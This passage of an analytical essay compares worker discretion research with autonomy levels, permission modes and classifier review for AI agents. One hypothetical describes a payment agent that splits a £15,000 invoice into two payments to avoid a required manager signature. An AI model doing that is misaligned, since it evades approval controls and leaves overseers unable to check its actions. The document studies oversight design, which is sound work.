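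The car workers' position did not last either. *The West Midlands Automotive Industry* (Donnelly, Begley and Collis, 2016) reports that the West Midlands, the region around Coventry, produced about 60 per cent of the cars made in Britain in the early 1970s and 18 per cent by 2008. The decline shows how far a group's importance to an industry can fall within a working lifetime, though output figures cannot show how much discretion the remaining workers had.

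### The flexible firm

In the 1980s the division between central and peripheral workers returned as advice to managers. In *Manpower Strategies for Flexible Organisations* (1984), John Atkinson of the Institute of Manpower Studies described a "flexible firm" with a core of permanent employees who could move between tasks. Part-time and temporary staff, whose numbers the firm could raise or cut with demand, surrounded this core, and subcontractors and the self-employed were further out. Core employees received security in return for adaptability, much as in Friedman's account. But Atkinson's firm chose its core employees for the skills it needed, and workers' resistance had little influence on that choice.

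In *The "Flexible Firm": Fixation or Fact?* (1988), Anna Pollert argued that the model mixed a description of what firms did with a recommendation of what they should do, and that there was little evidence of employers following such a plan. Many had used part-time and temporary workers for years for other reasons. She also objected to treating these workers as marginal, since whole industries, such as retailing, depended on them.

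Her objection shows that "essential" can describe either the work or the individual worker. A supermarket cannot open without people at the tills, but it can replace any one of them within days. In Friedman's scheme, such workers are peripheral unless they organise, because managers care how hard it would be to do without these particular people. Doing important or skilled work gives a worker little protection if many others can do the job.

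Abgeller and colleagues point out that during the pandemic, many of the frontline workers who kept society running could not work from home and were more likely to face direct control and health risks. They link this to Friedman's distinction between central and peripheral workers. Their interviews cannot test the link because they spoke only to professionals, whom they found through personal contacts and then those people's contacts.

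The interviews are more informative about differences in discretion among people who were all highly qualified. One programme manager said she didn't mind how her staff spent the day as long as they met their deadlines. A researcher resigned after her manager demanded timesheets accounting for every hour. Several people had little formal supervision because anyone could see whether they had delivered their work. Much of the difference seems to have depended on the manager and on how easily others could judge the results.

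One management consultant's experience closely resembles Friedman's account of how loyalty fails. His firm had laid off staff and cut pay at the start of the pandemic because it expected revenue to fall. Revenue rose, but the firm did not reverse the cuts, and he told the researchers that this made him feel less loyal. He had once controlled his own client meetings and travel, but now had to follow his team leaders' schedule. Working away from the office also made him feel replaceable, and he no longer felt like a central worker even though he was still a skilled professional.

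### How well skill predicts discretion

Duncan Gallie, Alan Felstead and Francis Green examined the economy as a whole in *Changing Patterns of Task Discretion in Britain* (2004), using national surveys of employees from 1992 to 2001. Interviewers had asked people how much influence they had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them and to what standard. Over those years jobs came to require more skill, but employees reported less discretion. Thompson observed that discretion fell most sharply among technical and professional employees, which makes the result harder to reconcile with a simple link between skill and discretion. In later rounds, including the Skills and Employment Survey of 2024, discretion has not returned to its level of the early 1990s.

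People with more education may expect more say, and so report less influence in the same job. But the questions were about influence over particular decisions, so expectations should affect the answers less than they would affect answers about satisfaction. Rising expectations would also have to explain a fall that lasted for decades.

Skill is still a fair guide to who has discretion at any one time. Professionals generally report more of it than machine operators, and an employer who depends on knowledge it lacks has to leave some decisions to the people who have it. But skill does not explain changes in discretion well. The Armstrong Whitworth craftsmen gained discretion and the Bristol engine workers gave some up, without any comparable change in their skills. In both cases, the balance of bargaining power and the firm's ability to measure the work seem to have mattered more.

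Employers have often given discretion to workers they could not easily replace or were afraid to provoke. Neither is evidence that those workers would use discretion well, so employers' practice gives less support than one might expect to the idea of giving more capable AI agents more latitude.

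## When giving workers discretion improves results

Friedman explains why managers grant discretion, but a manager who grants it to prevent a strike may get worse work in return. Economists have asked more directly when an employer gains by letting someone else decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave an influential answer, using a mathematical model of a principal, such as the owner of a firm, and a subordinate, whom economists call the agent.

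### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

Aghion and Tirole define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. A board of directors may have the right to reject any of the executives' plans, yet approve nearly all of them because it knows too little to do anything else. The executives then have real authority without formal authority. Friedman similarly distinguishes being in charge from directing the work, but Aghion and Tirole explain the gap between formal and real authority by what each party knows.

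In the model, the principal hires the subordinate to look into several possible projects, of which they will carry out at most one. At first the projects all look alike, but some would be so bad for one party or the other that neither would choose a project at random. The parties investigate separately, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The party without formal authority then makes a recommendation, and the other chooses.

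The model uses these symbols:

- B is the profit that the principal gets from the project she likes best.
- b is the private benefit that the subordinate gets from the project he likes best, such as easier work or better career prospects.
- α (alpha) is the share of B that the principal can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. It lies above 0 and can be as high as 1, where his favourite serves her as well as her own.
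- β (beta) is the share of b that the subordinate can expect from the principal's favourite project.
- E is the probability that the principal learns what the projects are worth, and e is the probability that the subordinate does. Each party raises this probability by putting in more effort.
- gₚ(E) and gₐ(e) are the costs of that effort to the principal and the subordinate. They rise more and more steeply as the probability approaches 1.

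Aghion and Tirole call α and β congruence parameters, because they measure how closely the two parties' interests agree. The payoffs depend on who has formal authority:

| | Principal keeps authority | Subordinate holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's payoff | EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E) | eαB + (1 − e)EB − gₚ(E) |
| Subordinate's payoff | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − gₐ(e) |

If the principal keeps authority and knows what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite and earns B. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his recommendation, because she would rather have his favourite than nothing, and earns αB on average. If the subordinate holds authority, he picks his own favourite when he knows what the projects are worth and otherwise follows the principal's advice.

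### An owner, an engineer and a new machine

Suppose the owner of a factory asks an engineer to find a new machine. The machine that suits her best would earn 100 (in thousands of pounds, say), and the one that suits the engineer best would earn her 80 on average, so α is 0.8. She has a 40 per cent chance of finding out which machine is which, and the engineer has a 50 per cent chance. Leaving aside the cost of looking, these are her profits:

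| Who is informed | Probability | Owner decides | Engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 | 100 | 80 |
| Only the owner | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the engineer | 0.3 | 80 | 80 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected profit | | 64 | 60 |

Who has the right to decide matters only when the owner and the engineer are both informed. In that case, which happens a fifth of the time, the owner loses 20 by letting the engineer choose, so delegation lowers her payoff by 4 on average. The general formula for this average loss is eE(1 − α)B. None of its factors can be negative, so with effort fixed the principal can never gain by handing over formal authority. At best she breaks even, for instance when the subordinate wants exactly what she wants.

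This is true no matter how much the engineer knows. If he is informed and she is not, she already takes his advice, so giving him the right to decide adds nothing. A subordinate's greater knowledge is therefore a good reason to listen to him, but not enough reason by itself to give up the power to overrule him.

### How delegation can pay

Delegation can improve results because the engineer's effort depends on who has the last word. When the owner has it, his research is wasted whenever she is also informed, so a small increase in his chance of finding out is worth (1 − E)b to him, or 0.6b in the example. When he has it, the same increase is worth (1 − βE)b, or 0.68b with β also at 0.8, so he looks harder.

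The owner, by contrast, spends less time on the question when the engineer decides. Raising her own chance of finding out is then worth only (1 − e)B to her, or 50, compared with (1 − αe)B, or 60, when she decides herself.

If delegation raises the engineer's chance of being informed from 50 to 70 per cent and the owner's stays at 40, her expected profit rises from 64 to 68. With her chance still at 40, she would break even if his rose to 60. But if he reaches only 60 per cent and she cuts her own chance to 25, her expected profit falls to 58, and delegation benefits her only if she values the time saved at more than 6. In the basic model, the principal can gain from delegation only through the agent's greater initiative or savings in her own attention.

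Neither helps much when interests diverge. If α is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the owner expects 52 when she decides. If the engineer decides and she keeps looking as hard as before, she expects 40 whether or not he is informed. His favourite machine is worth no more to her than the 40 per cent chance that she finds a good one herself, so extra initiative from him gains her nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that once E is at least as large as α, a principal who has delegated would, if anything, prefer the subordinate to be uninformed. They conclude that she should keep the decisions she already understands well from experience.

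They add another benefit outside this basic comparison. People value making some decisions themselves, such as what to wear or how to live outside working hours, and may accept lower pay or give way on other matters in return. So it makes sense for a principal to delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate, and to keep those where his choice could hurt her badly. Division managers often make manufacturing and purchasing decisions, while head office handles advertising or union bargaining, which affect the whole firm.

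### When checking discourages effort

Aghion and Tirole's result depends on the assumption that nobody knows the right project at the start. More checking then makes the subordinate less willing to look for it. They contrast this with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what would count as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes people behave better. Many jobs contain both kinds of decision. A purchasing manager has to find a good supplier and also avoid taking bribes, so an employer could sensibly let the manager choose the supplier while auditing the accounts closely.

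A subordinate may also have an easy option that benefits him and harms the principal. Suppose the engineer knows without any research that a dealer would reward him for buying a machine the factory can't use. With full authority, he might buy it and do less research than before. Aghion and Tirole propose that the principal rule out such a project in advance if both parties know about it, or keep a veto in case one turns up later. Once the project is excluded, delegation again increases the engineer's effort.

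A principal who keeps formal authority can still encourage initiative by being too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole reach the odd conclusion that a firm should always keep its managers somewhat overloaded. An additional subordinate takes up so much of the manager's attention that hiring him would lose money if the others behaved as before, but they expect less interference and show more initiative. A manager could instead promise to take time off, but her subordinates wouldn't believe her, since she would gain by coming back to check on them.

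Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, a long investigation uses up much of the time the firm has to sell it, so the principal approves the proposal after a brief look or none at all. She gives up real authority to save time, even if the proposal is no better than usual.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can start without permission and the principal can stop him later at a cost. Suppose the engineer has ordered a machine that is worthless to the owner, and cancelling the order would cost her 80. She cancels if the right machine would earn 150, but lets the order stand if it would earn 50. The engineer has more reason to take the initiative than if he needed approval beforehand, and the owner is still protected against the costliest mistakes, provided she discovers them in time to reverse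 them.

Authority also affects what people tell each other. Suppose the engineer has early information that would make the owner's investigation easier. If the owner keeps authority, the engineer gains by sharing it only if β is larger than e. With β at 0.8 and e at 0.5, he tells her because he would probably be content with her choice, but with β at 0.4 and the same e, he keeps quiet because he expects to do better if she stays uninformed and has to accept his proposal. So an employer who keeps authority over people with very different aims may also learn less from them.

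Aghion and Tirole take α and β as given, though they mention that recruitment, training and career prospects might change them. Friedman's responsible autonomy includes such efforts to bring workers' aims closer to the firm's. In the model, discretion without those efforts serves the firm poorly when α is low.

### Procurement officers in Punjab

Real authority is hard to measure, and firms usually don't assign it at random. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) assigned authority at random in a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. The experiment included 600 procurement officers in 26 districts who bought everyday supplies, such as paper and pens, for public offices. Monitors in the government's accounting service had to approve the officers' spending and could delay a purchase by asking for more documents.

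The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. The first group received more autonomy. Its officers had cash to make small purchases without prior approval, and monitors could demand only documents on a fixed list. The second group could earn bonuses for getting good value for money. The third group received both changes, and the fourth carried on as before.

An officer can save money by buying worse goods, so the researchers had officers in all four groups record the details of their purchases in an online system, then compared the prices of similar items. Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9 per cent without lowering quality. Bonuses alone had little effect on average.

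The researchers assigned the groups at random, so differences between the officers or their offices probably don't explain the saving. But the autonomy treatment combined several changes, including the cash and the shorter list of documents, and the average result can't separate their effects. The officers also still had to report each purchase in detail. The experiment is evidence for removing some approvals before a purchase when someone can measure the price and quality afterwards.

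The officers spent more time on procurement when they had more autonomy, which is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's account of initiative. But the extra time led to lower prices only where monitors had been causing delays, so extra effort alone does not explain the saving.

### Public projects in Nigeria

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied the same question across Nigeria's civil service, which had largely kept the structure it inherited from Britain. They collected independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 projects run by ministries and federal agencies. Most were construction projects such as roads and buildings. Of all the projects, 38 per cent never started.

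The researchers also surveyed civil servants in 63 organisations about how they were managed. One index measured autonomy, including how far staff contributed to policy and could adapt to each project's peculiarities. Another measured incentives and monitoring, such as whether managers collected and reviewed performance indicators and rewarded good results. Completion rates were higher where staff had more autonomy and lower where there were more incentives and monitoring.

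In their 2013 working paper, Rasul and Rogger estimate the difference at 18 per cent for autonomy and 14 per cent for monitoring, for an increase of one standard deviation in the relevant index. A standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average, so this roughly compares an ordinary organisation with one that gives noticeably, but not exceptionally, more autonomy or monitors that much more.

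These figures are correlations, and causation could run the other way. A ministry whose projects keep failing may introduce more monitoring, and one with competent staff may trust them with more autonomy. The researchers recorded how complex each project was, which makes it less likely that the autonomous organisations had easier work. Unlike Bandiera and colleagues, however, they could not assign management practices at random. IGC (2014), a policy summary from the International Growth Centre, which supported the research, states that autonomy "significantly increase[s]" completion and quality. The published article more carefully calls the relationship an association.

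The monitoring result is hard to interpret because the index combines watching people with rewarding them. Rasul and Rogger suggest that the rewards were poorly targeted. Civil servants have many tasks and may neglect the ones managers don't reward. Managers' evaluations were also partly subjective, so staff could spend their time pleasing the evaluator instead of finishing a road. If this explanation is right, better measures of performance might have helped as much as less monitoring.

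### Setting a minimum in the laboratory

Both field studies concern organisations whose approvals and evaluations may already have been poor. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) removed those complications to test whether people work less simply because someone has chosen to control them.

The researchers paired students, one as principal and the other as agent. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received two for each one given. An agent who cared only about money would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. Agents stated what they would give in either case, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses to both.

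| Minimum available | Average given without the minimum | Average given with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Principals who imposed a minimum contribution of 5 earned about 24 points on average, while those who didn't earned about 50. The difference was smaller with a minimum of 10 and nearly vanished with a minimum of 20. The minimum forced selfish people to give something, but most people gave less when the principal imposed one. Many of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust or a limit on their freedom.

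Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the rules, rather than the principal, set the minimum. People gave considerably more than when a principal had imposed the same minimum. So the limit itself seems to have mattered less than the principal's choice to impose it.

Whether such a minimum raises the average contribution depends on how many workers are generous and how strongly they react to it. In a group of ten, for example, four workers might give nothing and six might give 35 points each, for an average of 21. A minimum of 10 brings the selfish four up to 10. If the generous six are offended and drop to 20, the average falls to 16. If they drop only to 30, it rises to 22. The generous workers give less in both cases, but only in the first does that loss exceed the 40 points gained from the selfish four.

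Later experiments look more like the second case. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times, with 476 participants from different student groups. They mostly found that people contributed less in response to control, but usually not by enough to cancel what principals gained from the minimum. The original result therefore shows that control can backfire, but is a poor guide to how often it does.

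Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about imaginary work situations. As in the original study, people reported losing motivation when an employer controlled them. To investigate why these answers didn't match behavior in the game, the researchers ran it with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they did. Without money at stake, the hidden costs of control outweighed its benefits. People seem to resent control more in hypothetical choices than in choices that cost them money, which is a reason for caution about interviews and surveys in which workers predict how they would react to closer supervision.

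How people arrive at a minimum may also matter. In *Norms and Contracting* (2012), Kessler and Leider let the two parties make an informal agreement about effort, and found that a minimum they had agreed on often did not reduce effort. Employers and workers usually have an understanding of this kind, while Falk and Kosfeld's students met anonymously and only once. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment isolates a psychological effect well, but it can't show how large that effect is in a workplace with wages, colleagues and possible promotions.

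### Whose aims are worse aligned

All three lines of research give some support to the idea that control can do more harm than good, but the apparent source of the harm differs. In the laboratory, workers respond to control by withdrawing goodwill. Rasul and Rogger suspect that badly designed rewards cause the harm. In Punjab, much of the trouble came from the people doing the checking.

Aghion and Tirole's basic model cannot capture that last possibility, because it measures every result by the principal's own profit. In a large organisation, a worker's supervisor is usually somebody else's subordinate and has their own aims. Taking a decision away from the worker may therefore give it to a supervisor who serves the organisation no better.

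Suppose an unsupervised government purchasing officer would overpay by 8 per cent, through carelessness or favours to a friend, and a monitor would reduce this to 3 per cent. If the monitor also takes months to release the money, suppliers who expect the delay may raise their prices by 10 per cent. The government would then overpay by 13 per cent, which is worse than the 8 per cent it would overpay without the monitor. If the monitor is prompt and suppliers add only 2 per cent, the government overpays by 5 per cent and supervision is the better choice.

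Bandiera and colleagues found that autonomy lowered prices more where monitors had a stronger tendency to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Bonuses seemed ineffective on average, but they worked where monitors did not cause delays. A bonus gives officers a reason to look for better prices, but they can do little to earn it when a monitor is holding up their purchases.

This comparison is less secure than the main result because the researchers randomised the officers' autonomy but not the monitors' speed. Districts with slow monitors may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer suppliers. Still, if those districts simply had worse officers, it would be hard to explain why autonomy and bonuses showed opposite patterns.

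The Nigerian evidence is harder to interpret. According to IGC, autonomy was more strongly associated with good results in organisations where more civil servants reported seeing corrupt practices. This makes sense if the corruption was mostly among supervisors, or if corrupt managers used procedures to extract favours from everyone below them. It would be surprising if the staff given discretion were themselves corrupt. The reports do not show who was corrupt, so the finding is consistent with the Punjab result but does not confirm it.

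These studies do not show that autonomy protects against corruption in general. The same reasoning favours closer control when the supervisor is diligent and the worker is corrupt. The purchases in Punjab were also small and ordinary, so an officer who abused the new freedom could do only limited harm before somebody noticed.

The experiment also does not show whether the government could have saved as much by changing the monitors instead of the officers' authority. A deadline for approvals might have removed the delays while keeping the check on prices, but Bandiera and colleagues did not test one on its own.

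## Capability, autonomy and permission in AI agents

The procurement officers in Punjab received cash to spend and freedom from prior approval at the same time. A company can make these two changes separately for an AI agent.

### Four properties of an agent

An agent's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice, including whether it stays within its instructions. The company has to find out both, but it can decide how much latitude the agent gets. That latitude consists of the agent's permission (the tools, data and accounts it can use) and its autonomy level (how far its designer or user lets it proceed without human involvement).

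Suppose the agent that maintains the company's billing software could find the tax error, fix it and release the correction on its own. The company gives it read access only, and a programmer applies any fix it suggests. This agent has high capability, narrow permission and a low autonomy level. In the accounts department, a cheaper, less capable agent reads and pays suppliers' invoices. It misreads one invoice in twenty, but it has access to the company's payment system and runs overnight unsupervised. This agent is more dangerous than the first, because if 400 invoices arrive, it will make about 20 wrong payments by morning.

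Two agents can differ in propensity even when the other three properties are the same. Suppose two payment agents read invoices equally well and hold the same keys. Company policy requires a manager's signature for any payment above £10,000. When an invoice for £15,000 arrives, one agent waits for the manager and the other splits the bill into two payments of £7,500. A test of how accurately they read invoices would not have revealed this difference.

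A written instruction affects an agent's propensity, while a technical limit affects its permission. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, makes the same distinction. *Choose a permission mode* gives the example of a user who types "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send its changes to the shared copy of the code. That instruction may be lost in a long session, when the software condenses old messages to save space, but a deny rule in the software's settings stays in force.

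Researchers use "autonomy" in more than one way. Lassiter and Bent treat it as a capacity to operate without guidance, and collect methods for measuring it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Requiring a very capable agent to ask before every step reduces its autonomy in the second sense but not in the first. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which depends largely on the agent's tools and so resembles permission.

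### Oversight and impact

The Society of Automotive Engineers grades cars on a scale from no automation to full automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts this scale to AI agents. At A.0, an agent acts only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task. At A.2 it automates several, but the principal must stay ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it needs no help in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it does everything without oversight.

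Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, but their autonomy levels mostly describe how involved the principal is. A company could move an agent from A.4 to A.2 by having a programmer watch it, without changing the model.

They give a separate score for how much an agent can affect, which they call efficacy. The score combines the agent's impact within its environment (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with the type of environment (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). If each list is numbered from 1 to 3, the score is the sum of the two numbers minus one, so it ranges from E.1 to E.5. An agent with constrained impact on a physical environment therefore scores E.3, as does one with intermediate impact that works through people. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment.

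The payment agent is hard to place on this scale. In a mediated environment, people turn the agent's output into real effects, and in a physical one, the agent handles tangible objects. A bank transfer needs neither a person to carry it out nor a tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores as a rough guide and suggest adding factors such as speed, scale and reversibility, which would help with this case.

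Two further scales grade how complex a goal the agent can pursue and how general it is. Together the four scales form a profile, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up for four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless car. The same model can have very different profiles, because new tools or a new environment change what it can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the profiles to help developers and regulators match oversight to the agent, but they do not derive a permitted autonomy level from them and have not tested whether using them prevents harm.

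They do set a condition for full autonomy (A.5), which they consider undesirable unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained, the agent is robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited. This is almost the opposite of capability-based tiering, which gives agents more latitude the higher their measured ability.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues want developers to choose an autonomy level deliberately instead of letting it rise with capability. They illustrate this with a single request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes:

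- As an operator (level 1), the user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
- As a collaborator (level 2), the user edits the agent's plan, keeps part of the work and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- As a consultant (level 3), the user comments on the plan and advises the agent on what to read, but may have no way to take over.
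- As an approver (level 4), the user supplies passwords, signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck.
- As an observer (level 5), the user can read a log of the agent's activity and switch it off, but cannot redirect it.

At level 4, the agent takes over choices that the user makes at level 3. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The level 4 user, called an approver, resembles the workers in Braverman's account of job enrichment, who choose among alternatives that management has fixed, except that here the agent fixes them.

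The developer chooses the agent's level of autonomy, but other people may want proof of it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests and, if satisfied, issue a certificate. The certificate would cover only one set of technical specifications in one environment, so the developer would need to renew it after giving the agent, for example, a tool for changing databases.

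The tests could be assisted evaluations. Evaluators first run the agent without help, and if it reaches a pass mark, they rate it level 5. Otherwise they add the help an approver would give, then the help a consultant would give, and so on until it passes. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent, and an agent completes 70 per cent of its tasks alone and 93 per cent once someone answers its requests for approval. The evaluators would rate it level 4.

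However, an agent may fail the unaided round because its designers made it stop for approval or because it cannot do the work. The evaluation assigns the same autonomy level in either case, so it partly restores the link between autonomy and capability that Feng and colleagues wanted to break. The certificates and the evaluation are still proposals.

### Capability as an upper limit

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme for use at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. It has one scale for what a system can do and another for what the company allows:

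| Capability | Highest allowed level | What people do at that level |
|---|---|---|
| C1: recognises patterns when called | A1, "hands on" | Call the agent for single, local tasks |
| C2: reasons well enough to advise | A2, "instructions on" | Take the agent's advice and act themselves |
| C3: completes defined tasks with tools | A3, "eyes on" | Supervise the agent's actions |
| C4: plans and completes work from a goal | A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits beforehand |
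| C5: runs whole operations | A5, "mind off" | Set policies only |

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which limits the level of autonomy it can be given. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. The company can later raise or lower the allowed level without reassessing capability, for instance when it has a better way of undoing mistakes.

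Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate it C4 because it can detect a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, but the company holds it at A3 because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It has a C3 rating but may only advise (A2), because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment down a well.

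These cases show that a company can apply the scheme to working systems. Zheng and colleagues also present the cases as evidence that the scheme manages risk effectively, but they do not compare errors or accidents with and without it, and they leave a wider evaluation to future work.

The capability scale grades the kind of work a system can do, not how often it gets the work right. The payment agent uses tools to complete a defined task, so it could count as C3 despite misreading one invoice in twenty. The cap would stop the company from leaving the agent unsupervised overnight, but reviewers would have to consider its error rate separately when assessing the risk.

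The cap can also be too strict. Feng and colleagues see no problem with a less capable agent working alone on simple, well-defined tasks. A program that recognises receipts and files them by date might rate only C1, so the ExxonMobil scheme would let it work only when somebody called it, even if misfiling a receipt did little harm.

### Testing before and during deployment

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose that an agent pass tests for its autonomy level before a company deploys it. The company first defines an "operational envelope", which specifies the agent's permitted actions, the subjects it may reason about, the safety rules it must always follow, the applicable regulations and its autonomy level.

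At L0 the agent suggests actions, and at L1 it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At L2 it acts within set limits and refers cases to a person when its confidence is low. At L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. In one example, a compliance agent at L2 may flag suspicious transactions and file reports on them, but this autonomy does not permit it to approve loans or make trades.

Each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal treat this as a design requirement and do not specify the numbers. The certificate applies to one version of the agent and records a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. The tests cover both capability and propensity, since some scenarios check calculations while others test whether the agent can be persuaded to skip a compliance check.

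Tuan and Sanyal's pilot tested how well the framework generates scenarios, not whether certified agents behave better at work. It produced 1,800 scenarios for financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare. Scenarios based on a structured description of an industry's rules covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1 per cent for scenarios based on imaginary users. The method's advantage over ordinary prompting disappeared after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Because the scenarios covered less than half of the requirements, an agent could pass and still break a rule that no scenario had tested.

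A test result can also stop being relevant after deployment, even if the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's authority as it works. In simplified notation:

Aₜ = F(A, Xₜ, Eₜ, Cₜ, P), where Aₜ ≤ A

- Aₜ is the agent's authority at time t.
- A is the most authority that the principal is willing to give it.
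- Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings.
- Eₜ is the evidence about the agent that is both valid and applicable at that time.
- Cₜ is the set of claims this evidence supports, such as that a trading strategy is safe.
- P is the policy on risk that applies to the principal.

The function F stands for the rules that determine the agent's authority from these inputs. The sign ≤ means that this authority is no more permissive than the ceiling in any respect.

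Shajari treats permission to act and independence in acting as separate parts of authority, alongside others such as spending limits and the right to delegate. Suppose a trading agent has passed its tests in a calm market, and prices then begin to swing violently. The test results, though still genuine, no longer apply. The policy might let the agent keep placing orders but require a person to approve each one, or it might leave permission and independence unchanged and lower the maximum order size. The agent can regain its lost authority when the market calms down or when new tests cover violent markets.

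An agent can also lose latitude when it improves. If it learns new skills or its developer updates the model, the old tests may not apply to the new version, so the agent might be allowed to do less until someone tests it again.

The system must also catch actions that it authorised before an agent's authority changed. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a number. The system might approve an order under number 41, but while the order waits in a queue, the agent's authority shrinks and the number becomes 42. The system then rejects the order just before it would take effect, because its number is out of date. Shajari tested this check, along with the reduction and recovery of authority, in a prototype connected to a simulated broker. The tests show that the mechanism can work in software, but not that it prevents losses in real trading or works in other fields.

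### The choices in current coding agents

Makers of coding agents let users choose an agent's latitude. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for its agent, Codex. The sandbox mode sets what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask for approval.

Codex has three sandbox modes. In read-only mode, it can inspect files but needs approval to change them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can edit files and run routine commands within the project, with network access off by default. Full access removes these limits. Under the common approval policies OpenAI describes, Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never asks.

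A user can combine read-only mode with a policy of never asking for approval, so that Codex works without interruption but can only read. Full access without approvals gives Codex both wide permission and high autonomy, and OpenAI advises against it.

When Codex starts, it checks whether the project is under version control, which stores earlier versions of files so that programmers can restore them. If so, it recommends workspace-write mode; otherwise, it recommends read-only mode. The recommendation appears to depend on how easily someone could undo a mistake, not on how capable the model is. Even in workspace-write mode, Codex cannot alter the folder that holds the version history.

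Users can also hand the approvals to another agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because Codex keeps the same sandbox and needs approval for the same actions. But a person is less involved, so the autonomy level rises while permission stays the same. Feng and colleagues might not count this as more autonomy, because in their scheme an agent's user can be another AI system.

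Claude Code offers six modes, which Anthropic describes as different trade-offs between convenience and oversight:

- In manual mode, it reads files without asking but asks before most other actions.
- In accept-edits mode, it also edits files and runs common file commands in the working folder.
- In plan mode, it explores the code and proposes changes, but normally makes none until the user approves the plan.
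- In auto mode, it can do most things without asking, while a second model, the classifier, checks the riskier actions.
- In "don't ask" mode, it runs pre-approved and read-only commands and refuses anything that would need a prompt.
- In bypass mode, it skips nearly all prompts and checks. Anthropic recommends this only inside an isolated environment.

In auto mode, an agent fixing the tax error could edit the billing code and send the change to the shared repository. By default, the classifier would block the agent from releasing the new version to customers or changing the structure of the live database.

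When auto mode launched, developers had to switch it on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By September 2026 it was the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still started in manual mode. Users can change the mode, but many who never choose one now give the agent much more independence than before.

An employer can limit its staff's choices. In Claude Code, for example, administrators can turn off auto mode and bypass mode. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration for the company's own employees, which allows only the read-only and workspace-write modes and uses automatic review.

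Both products also reduce an agent's independence if the reviewer keeps rejecting its actions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In its current open-source version, Codex stops work on the request after three denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. These rules depend on what the agent tries to do, which is closer to propensity than to capability. But rejections are a crude measure of propensity, because repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, according to Anthropic.

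### The schemes on Friedman's continuum

Friedman's continuum can show how much of the work an agent may direct under each scheme. The match is only partial because responsible autonomy also depends on winning workers' loyalty, which none of these scales measures.

| Scheme | Nearest to direct control | Nearest to responsible autonomy | Who decides, and on what basis | Does it tier by capability? |
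|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.0: acts only as dictated | A.5: no oversight | Developers and regulators use the profile as a guide | No |
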